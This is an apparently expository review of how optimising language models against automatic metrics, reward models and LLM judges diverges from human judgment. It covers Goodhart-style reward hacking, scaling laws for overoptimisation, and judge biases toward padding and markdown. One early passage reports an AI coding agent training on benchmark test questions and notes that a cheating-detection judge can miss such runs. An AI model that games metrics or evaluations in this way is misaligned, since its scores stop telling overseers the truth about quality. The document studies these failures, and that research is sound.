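Rank and colleagues did not use human raters. Five of the benchmarks count exact or correct answers, and GPT-5-mini judged the other two, creative writing and health advice. The lack of human raters hardly matters for function calling, because people can add little to an automatic check of whether a call has the right arguments. It matters a lot for writing, but there the agents lost even on the judge's score. Opus 4.6's models averaged 7.8%, and the official releases averaged 70.2%. The results therefore don't show whether people would like the output of a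 model that had beaten an expert-built one on a writing metric.

The 89% score also warrants some caution. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on the function-calling test questions in runs with three of the four base models, apparently because the public dataset labels them "train". An LLM judge checked the runs for cheating, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. The 89% run presumably passed this check, but the judge can miss cheating. The run was also unusually good, since the same agent averaged 30.8% on this test across all its runs.

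### Fifty experiments by an agent

Prolific's 2026 study of automated research, *When does autoresearch need a human?*, included human raters. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic metrics need human checks.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve the preference training of SmolLM2-360M, a very small chat model. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of answer pairs in which GPT-4 had labelled the better answer. The agent's target was accuracy on pairs that were not in the training data. If p is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and p₀ the probability from the original model, a pair counts as correct when

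log [p(better) / p₀(better)] > log [p(worse) / p₀(worse)].

In other words, training has to raise the better answer's probability by a larger factor than the worse answer's. For the untrained model both sides are zero, which Prolific counts as an accuracy of 0.500. Unlike the metrics discussed so far, this one doesn't use any text the model writes, so it could fall even if the model's answers improved.

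The agent had 50 slots of about ten minutes each, five of which failed before it could start. The default recipe scored 0.464. The agent tried different learning rates, optimiser settings and loss variants, and kept a change whenever a single run scored better. One run reached 0.508, but the agent could not reproduce it. The final recipe scored 0.492, slightly above the default but still below the untrained model's 0.500.

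A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model, showed it the 50 results, and asked for something the search had not explored. The model suggested keeping only the pairs with a clear difference in quality and using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This scored 0.628, and a second version with a larger LoRA reached 0.648. Prolific says this took about five minutes of human effort, and the researcher had not suggested either technique. The agent had listed LoRA early in the search but never tried it.

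Prolific retrained the recipes for about an hour each, then had 305 participants make 1,507 blind comparisons among all five models on 50 everyday prompts. The metric scores in its write-up come from the earlier, shorter runs.

| Recipe | Metric | Human win rate against the untrained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: default | 0.464 | 52.7% | 44.2–61.0% |
| B: agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% | 43.2–60.8% |
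| C: LoRA and filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% | 57.6–74.2% |
| D: as C, with a larger LoRA | 0.648 | 59.7% | 50.9–67.9% |

In Prolific's study, the metric and the raters largely agreed. Participants preferred the two recipes that clearly raised the metric. Prolific presents A and B as a disagreement because they scored below the untrained model on the metric but slightly above it with participants. However, the human results for both are also compatible with no change or a small loss.

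The metric and the human raters might disagree about whether C or D is better. D has the higher metric score, but a Bradley-Terry ranking of all the human comparisons puts C first. Prolific attributes this to D's greater capacity to imitate the style GPT-4 rewards, which it says D took further than people like. Participants did complain of answers that were too long or rambling. But in direct comparisons they chose D over C 52.1% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show a preference, so the disagreement may not be real.

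Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the metric and the human ranking of the four recipes. With only four recipes, this means the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent recipes, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

The improvement clearly came after the human guidance, but the study can't show which part of the guidance mattered, because it covered only one search on one model and Prolific did not test other prompts. Prolific suggests that an automatic reminder to review the results and try something new might have worked just as well.

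### Slides trained on layout rules

The clearest human support for a metric-trained model comes from presentation slides. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, first fine-tuned two Qwen models on slide decks made by stronger models. It then applied reinforcement learning with five rules as the reward. Software renders each slide and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for each of the following:

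- **Shape:** the slide keeps the standard 16:9 ratio and does not run off the bottom.
- **Empty space:** visual content covers enough of the central area. Coverage below 20% scores 0 and coverage above 70% scores 1.
- **Collisions:** each overlap between elements, or element too close to the edge, costs half a point, so two errors bring the score to 0.
- **Balance:** content is spread fairly evenly between left and right and between top and bottom.
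- **Text size:** most text is between 14 and 52 pixels, with heavy penalties for anything below 12.

The reward is the plain average of the five scores. On the main test set, the best total out of 5 rose from 4.14 to 4.20 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 4.16 to 4.36 for the 35-billion one.

Three annotators from outside the project then compared decks from before and after reinforcement learning in 150 cases per model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the post-training deck for overall quality in 66.9% of comparisons for the smaller model and 71.8% for the larger, and for visual quality in 77.1% and 82.4%. These percentages are consistent with 450 votes per model, three for each case. Even if the annotators always agreed, leaving only 150 independent results, the confidence interval around 66.9% would run from about 59% to 74%.

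So people saw a substantial improvement where the metric showed a small one, the opposite of the usual result at WMT25. The smaller model's scores barely changed on any of the five rules, which makes a visual win rate of 77% hard to explain. Perhaps training removed a few bad slides that spoil a whole deck for a viewer but have little effect on the average score, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

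The metric and the annotators' judgments probably pointed in the same direction because any viewer would notice overlapping text and unreadable type, and a model can hardly raise the collision score without separating the elements. A model could more easily exploit the rule about empty space, which measures local contrast and would count decorative clutter as much as a useful chart.

The annotators compared each model only with its own earlier version, not with the models that taught it or with slides by a professional designer. On the total of the five rules, the larger Qwen model scored 4.36, higher than both of its teachers, GLM-5.2 (4.13) and Qwen-3.8-Max (4.08). But on the benchmark's own checklist, which an LLM judge applies and which includes content accuracy, the larger Qwen model scored 74.3 before reinforcement learning, below Qwen-3.8-Max's 82.8.

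### Research papers against published ones

*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared its system with human experts. The researchers took 200 papers accepted at two leading AI conferences and had a language model reduce each to a summary of the idea and a log of the experimental results. A pipeline of prompted agents, most of them running Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote a new paper from each summary and log.

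The pipeline involves no training, but it selects its output with a metric. After the first draft, an agent revises the paper in response to a simulated peer review. It keeps the revision if the review score rises, or if the score stays the same and the sub-scores are no worse on balance. Otherwise it reverts to the previous version and stops.

Two LLM judges scored the literature review in each paper, meaning its introduction and its section on related work, from 0 to 100.

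| Conference | Judge | PaperOrchestra | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| CVPR | GPT-5 | 54.0 | 53.7 |
| ICLR | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2 | 75.2 |
| ICLR | GPT-5 | 54.2 | 55.5 |

The generated reviews scored higher in three of the four comparisons. The only large lead came from Gemini, which had written the reviews.

Eleven AI researchers then compared papers side by side. PaperOrchestra's literature review lost to the published paper's in 57% of comparisons and won or tied the rest. The researchers made 180 judgments. If they divided them evenly among the three comparison systems, only about 60 involved the published papers, too few to measure the gap precisely. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, since some papers showed their authors' names, though the raters were told to ignore them.

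On literature reviews, the researchers' preferences correlated at only 0.09 with Gemini's and 0.28 with GPT-5's, while the two models' preferences correlated with each other at 0.57. Song and colleagues found that the models favored visible structure, such as paragraphs that go from problem to gap to solution, while the researchers preferred dense factual writing with a narrative.

The judges agreed more closely with the researchers on whole papers, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.65. In that comparison, the published papers did better on both the automatic scores and the researchers' assessments.

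PaperOrchestra beat two other AI writing systems with both researchers and automated judges, but its margin was smaller with the researchers. On literature reviews, its win rate was 50 to 68 percentage points higher than its rivals' with the researchers and 88 to 99 points higher with the automated judges.

None of this isolates the effect of selecting by review score. Song and colleagues compared papers before and after the revision stage, and LLM judges preferred the revised version in about 80% of cases and never preferred the draft. The simulated acceptance rate also rose by about 20 points, but this was almost guaranteed because the rate was calculated with the same reviewing software used to choose which revisions to keep. The human raters did not see the unrevised drafts.

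*LitReview Arena*, a platform where researchers compare anonymous literature reviews in their own fields, supports the finding from human raters. These experts judged drafts by current AI systems to be far behind human-written ones, especially where a review requires judgment and synthesis. Automatic evaluators often disagreed with the experts.

### When people confirmed the gain

The table summarizes the main comparisons. "Judge labels" are the GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback, and the metric result in the last row comes from the CVPR papers.

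| Task | Target metric | Comparator | Metric result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | ROUGE-L alone | Same network, supervised | ROUGE-1: 41.2 vs 38.3 | Readability: 4.18 vs 6.76 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L and supervised loss | Same network, supervised | ROUGE-1: 39.9 vs 38.3 | Readability: 7.04 vs 6.76 |
| News summaries | ROUGE, for choosing sentences | Earlier specialist network | Higher ROUGE | Preferred |
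| Function calling | Test accuracy | Google's release | 89% vs 67% | Not measured |
| Chat, agent alone | Judge labels | Untrained model | 0.492 vs 0.500 | 52.1% wins |
| Chat, after guidance (C) | Judge labels | Untrained model | 0.628 vs 0.500 | 66.4% wins |
| Slides, smaller model | Five layout rules | Same model before reinforcement learning | 4.20 vs 4.14 | 66.9% wins |
| Slides, larger model | Five layout rules | Same model before reinforcement learning | 4.36 vs 4.16 | 71.8% wins |
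| Literature reviews | Simulated review score | Published papers | Gemini: 78.3 vs 71.1; GPT-5: 54.0 vs 53.7 | 43% wins or ties |

In these examples, larger metric gains did not consistently lead to better human ratings. The smaller slide model gained almost nothing on its metric but won two thirds of the human comparisons. The network trained on ROUGE alone had the largest ROUGE gain but lost badly on readability.

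It seems to matter more which parts of the output the reward could damage. Of the two summarisers that people liked, one used a supervised loss to control the wording and the other used a separately trained rewriting network, so neither relied on ROUGE for this. The slide rules penalised faults that viewers can see and did not score the wording. Limiting how far training can move the model seems to matter less, at least for slides. The researchers tried training with and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the top-scoring version of the larger model was trained without it.

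Most of the confirmed gains are over the same model before tuning, which is much easier to beat than a finished system that specialists built for the task. The 2018 summariser is the only system in the table that beat a specialist-built one with human raters. PaperOrchestra's literature reviews did better than expert work on most of the judges' scores but worse with researchers. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT likewise scored above the Icelandic specialist system on automatic metrics but below it with human raters.

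## Why does the score keep rising after quality stops?

A metric's score for a text reflects the text's quality plus the metric's error. Selecting outputs with high scores, or training a model to produce them, favours both good texts and texts that the metric overrates. Human raters may therefore see a smaller gain than the metric shows, no gain, or a loss, depending on how much quality and error vary and whether the texts the metric overrates most tend to be bad.

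### Selecting on a noisy score

The score is s = q + e, where q is quality and e is error. Suppose q and e are independent across a model's outputs for one prompt, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so picking the highest-scoring of 16 outputs (best-of-16) raises the average score by about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

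Quality and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so 1.25 of the 2.5 is a rise in quality and the other 1.25 is error in the winner's favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

The general formula appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI. If quality and error are independent and normal, with zero means, then

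average quality at score s = s × Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(e)].

In the example, quality rises by half as much as the score. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the fraction would be a quarter, and best-of-16 would raise the score by 3.5 and quality by 0.9. The fraction does not depend on the number of candidates. With 256 candidates instead of 16, the original example gives a gain of 4.0 in score and 2.0 in quality. Noise of this kind therefore makes the gain in quality smaller, but quality keeps rising as long as the score does.

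The discount is already enough for a metric-trained model to beat an expert pipeline on the metric and lose to it with human raters. Suppose specialists build a pipeline whose outputs have an average quality of 1.5. Nobody selected these outputs with the metric, so the metric's errors average out to zero and the pipeline also scores 1.5. The best-of-16 system scores 2.5, but its quality is only 1.25. Selection still improved that system, since its quality would be 0 without it.

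A developer who knew both variances could accurately predict the best-of-16 system's quality by halving its score. Halving would not change which of the 16 candidates the system selects, and it would be wrong for the pipeline, whose score needs no correction.

Researchers like best-of-n for this kind of analysis because the mathematics is simple, but developers also use it in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 did better than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

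### When quality levels off

Quality stops rising when the candidates are all about equally good. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, while the error still has a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then raises the score by 1.8 but quality by only 0.15. A developer would see a clear improvement on the metric that raters could hardly detect. This is likely to happen more as models improve, because most of their outputs for an easy prompt will be close to correct. Quality may also have an upper limit, since a translation can't have fewer than zero errors.

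The other way to get a plateau is through extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, which means that for every t > 0

e^(tx) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

Heavy-tailed errors become rarer as they get larger, but more slowly than any exponential function. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, an output that scores 10 probably gets about 5 from each, because two fairly unusual values are much more likely than one extremely unusual value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an output with a huge score is nearly always an ordinary text with one huge error.

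Kwa and colleagues prove two results about the average quality of outputs that score above a threshold, assuming the metric's error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, this average returns to that of unselected outputs as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit as the threshold rises.

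To illustrate the first case, suppose a metric measures quality perfectly, except that it adds a bonus to one output in 1,000. The bonuses are at least 10 points and vary so widely that when two outputs both receive one, the output with the larger bonus scores higher regardless of quality.

| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains a glitch | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
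| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

This metric would look almost perfect on a typical sample of a few hundred outputs. It would work well for choosing among 100 candidates but be useless for choosing among 5,000.

Developers often try to prevent such problems by limiting how far training can move the model. The usual measure of distance is KL divergence. If P₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing output x and P(x) is the trained model's, then

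KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / P₀(x)],

summed over all outputs. It is 0 if nothing has changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score you like at a KL divergence as close to 0 as you like. For example, suppose one output in a million scores 1,000 or more. A model that writes such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points on average. Its KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half that of best-of-2. A cap on KL would let this through.

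The scores of current reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best ones were so improbable that writing them 1% of the time would require more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails. An LLM judge that scores from 0 to 100 can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its errors have a maximum size.

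### When quality falls

If a metric's errors are independent of quality, selecting outputs by score can't make average quality worse than no selection, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. For a given error, a better output has a higher score and so a better chance of being selected. Selection can lower average quality only if high errors tend to occur in low-quality outputs.

Selecting outputs with higher scores can lower average quality even when quality and error are uncorrelated. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. The metric is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and for the rest it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so it is right on average at every level of quality. But because only the mediocre outputs have noisy scores, they make up most of the very high ones. These assumptions give an average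 quality of 0.74 for outputs that score at least 1, but only 0.34 for those that score at least 3. At even higher thresholds, average quality never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because among the outputs with noisy scores, those with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, average quality would keep rising with the threshold.

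Gao and colleagues sort such failures using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the metric is a noisy measure of quality, so high scores tend to overstate quality. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces texts unlike those the metric was trained on. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length far beyond what readers want. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the model actively manipulates the metric, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

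The summariser that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE alone is a good example of the extremal kind. Among fluent summaries, more overlap with the reference probably indicates a better summary, but training led the network to produce summaries that weren't fluent.

An error confined to the highest scores is especially harmful because selection favors the outputs with those scores. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy score equal to true quality for all but the top few percent, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. As n increased, the quality of the best-of-n output, the highest-scoring of n responses, rose and then fell. When the proxy was wrong for only the top 5%, a gentler selection rule, which only makes high-scoring outputs more likely to win, achieved 10% higher true quality than best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. At that point,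 the best-of-n output comes from the faulty 5% in 92% of cases. A validation study on random responses would have found that the proxy matched true quality 95% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This allows four shapes: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall. The theorem needs a stronger condition than they give, which is that average quality at each proxy score also turns at most once. Under that condition, developers could increase n until quality began to drop and stop there. The condition fails in the glitch example if every bonus is exactly 10 points. Quality would then fall to about 0.9 at 3,000 candidates and recover to about 1.5 at 10,000, because about ten candidates would have the glitch and best-of-n would select the one with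 the best text.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

The best-known evidence from human raters comes from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to choose between pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on their choices. They then trained summarisers by reinforcement learning, with the reward

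r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original supervised model, and its average is β times the KL divergence.

The researchers varied β to produce models that ranged from close to the supervised model to far from it. Labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the posts' own authors. With light optimisation, people preferred the models' summaries more often, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising but the actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. The most heavily optimised model had a KL divergence of 250, and its summaries were long, poor and full of odd mannerisms, though they still gave the gist of the post.

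The same project is also one of the clearest successes for training on a learned metric. Training stopped at KL divergences of 14 and 18 for the two final models. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. The larger model's summaries were longer, but they still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. So the reward model was a good training target up to a point, and the problems came from optimizing against it further.

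ROUGE was a worse target than a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the best of n, as scored by either ROUGE or a reward model. With ROUGE, human preference peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level.

They also checked how often the metrics and the labelers made the same choice between two summaries by the same model. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Both models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters.

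| Agreement with a labeler | Supervised model's summaries | Reward-trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE was slightly useful for judging the supervised model's summaries but useless for judging the better model's, even though nobody had trained that model on ROUGE. The labelers also agreed with one another less, which suggests that the better model's summaries were closer in quality. Their agreement rate of 60.4% has a standard error of almost six points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A metric can therefore become useless for choosing between outputs just because the outputs have improved.

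### Replacing the raters with a model

Measuring how quality changes throughout optimisation takes a great many human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they call the gold score, as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

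The gold score rose and then fell in both cases. Taking d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and setting the original model's gold score to 0, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the summarisation reward. For best-of-n, the KL divergence doesn't need to be measured, because it equals log n − (n − 1)/n if no two candidates tie. The square root in d makes sense because the highest of n normal draws grows roughly in proportion to √(log n), so the gain from selection alone would be close to a straight line in d. The αd term is that line, and the β term is the further loss in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the amount by which α falls below the slope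 of the proxy score to noise, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β, with a gold score of α² / 4β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd.

Best-of-n returns to its starting quality at d = α/β, which is twice the distance at which its quality peaks. Reinforcement learning returns to its starting quality at e ≈ 2.7 times its peak distance. The table uses made-up constants, with α = 1 for both methods, β = 0.2 for best-of-n and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

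| Method | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Best-of-1,400 (peak) | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (peak) | 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 250 | 15.8 | −1.65 |

With these constants, best-of-16 gets almost 80% of the gain that best-of-1,400 does, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 candidates reduces the gain only slightly. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the model the previous update produced, so it is more likely to produce a model worse than the one you started with.

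The KL figures for the two methods are not otherwise comparable, since reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell off more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimising the same proxy, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

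#### What the gold score leaves out

The gold standard in these experiments is also a reward model, and it makes mistakes too. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The curves are averages over many prompts, so one bad score barely changes them, but a mistake that the gold model makes consistently would be counted as quality.

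The proxies also have the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels, so they may share its errors. Optimizing for a shared error raises both scores, and the experiment would then show less overoptimization than human readers would notice. Gao and colleagues mention that their design leaves out a related gap between what labelers choose and what people want, for instance when labelers pick an answer that only looks right.

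The constants α and β come from one family of models and one set of prompts, so this paper doesn't give a β for any translation metric. The reinforcement-learning formula also can't be exactly right, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The useful result is the shape of the curve, which agrees with what Stiennon and colleagues saw with real people.

Kwa and colleagues note that independent, light-tailed errors would not produce a falling curve. Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are dependent, and that texts with very high errors have features people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

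### Training that never uses a score

Quality can fall under direct preference optimization (DPO) even though it has no explicit score to overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

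For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the constraint was loose, models often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the training problem having too few constraints. Many models can fit the labelled pairs equally well, and some of them put much of their probability on texts that are not in the data and so have no quality labels.

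The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data are therefore evidence of a hump, but not much evidence of its exact form. The win rates also come from GPT-4's judgments, so their decline doesn't directly show a decline in human preference.

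Developers can't rely on training statistics to decide when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues measured accuracy on labelled pairs, the same statistic Prolific's agent tried to improve, and found that it had no visible relation to the win rate among models of the same size. In Prolific's study, accuracy and win rate rose together, but the more accurate recipes also used filtered data and LoRA, which may have made them better.

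### How far a given number of labels can go

A reward model trained on more human choices should be safe to optimise for longer. Gao and colleagues saw this happen but couldn't find a simple formula for it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, derived from a selection problem much like the example with 16 candidates.

In their model, each possible response has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move the model by a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in quality is then at most

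σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula combines two limits. First, a model that stays within K of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of quality. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so a developer can at best pick the best of those 2pM, and the highest of that many normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

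Quality grows with √K, as in the earlier work, until K reaches about log(pM), after which more optimisation doesn't improve it. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so generating many more candidates than there are relevant comparisons doesn't help. More labels raise the maximum quality, but slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

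The theory gives a ceiling on quality but doesn't explain why quality falls after reaching it. Its best proxy scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons. The average score of the selected responses then equals their average quality, so the score would level off when quality does. Ordinary reward models don't guarantee this match, so their scores can keep rising after quality stops.

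To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

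A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels contained realistic noise. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) won by a statistically significant margin. The experiments therefore show that returns diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and the fit was good even though they were not. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human preferences and with training the model to future work.

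## What do LLM judges reward that readers do not?

A model trained on an LLM judge's verdicts can raise its win rate by producing more of whatever the judge consistently rewards, such as length or formatting. Rewarding a feature is an error only where readers don't also prefer it. The most useful experiments therefore have people compare the same pairs of texts as the judge, or use pairs that differ in a single feature.

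### Length

People tend to choose longer answers too. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages to human annotators and 12 LLM judges. The annotators chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. On overall quality, the two groups favoured the longer answer about equally when the answers differed in length by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than the annotators did. Longer answers also differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

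*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length. Four open models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer one won 74% of the time, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The models then had to rewrite each summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. This cut the average difference to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. No human readers took part, so it isn't clear how often people would have agreed with the judges when they originally chose the longer summary.

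*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how padding affects LLM judges' choices by pairing 50 answers with versions almost three times as long that elaborated without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded answer minus the share in which it chose the original.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used a simpler measure on 21 judges, some released as recently as March 2026. It correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers with human votes. Every correlation was below 0.011, and the paper concludes that length bias is now small. Five judges appear in both studies. The markdown scores, also from Soumik, work like the padding scores.

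| Judge | Padding score | Markdown score | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

The correlation evidently doesn't capture the effect of padding. Llama strongly preferred padded answers, yet its correlation is lower than Claude's, which slightly preferred the originals. Norman and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that judges no longer favor padding, and some leaderboards still adjust win rates for length. But Soumik's results show that not every judge has this bias. All five judges preferred a complete answer to one cut to 40% of its length in at least 88% of cases, so GPT-4o and Claude rewarded completeness without rewarding padding.

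### Formatting

For the markdown scores, Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, and averaged the results over both presentation orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, the fifth judge, chose it 53% of the time and two human annotators averaged 57%. With so few human judgments, the true figure for people could easily be 45% or 70%, but either would still be lower than the rates for those four judges.

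A model can easily exploit this bias by adding headings and bullet points without improving what it writes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding reduced the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but did not remove it. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the newest models may behave differently. Soumik varied only the formatting, so finding out whether judges overrate a confident tone would require a separate test.

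### Order of presentation

Order matters in a different way, because neither system owns the first position. Suppose that order alone decides a share f of the verdicts, that each system appears first half the time, and that the better system wins a share w of the remaining comparisons. Then

reported win rate = (1 − f) × w + f / 2.

If a system would win 70% of comparisons without order bias, but the order of the answers decides 40% of the judge's choices, the reported win rate is 62% when each system is shown first half the time. Order bias therefore makes the difference between systems look smaller, and it doesn't favour metric-trained systems unless the evaluation always shows the same system first.

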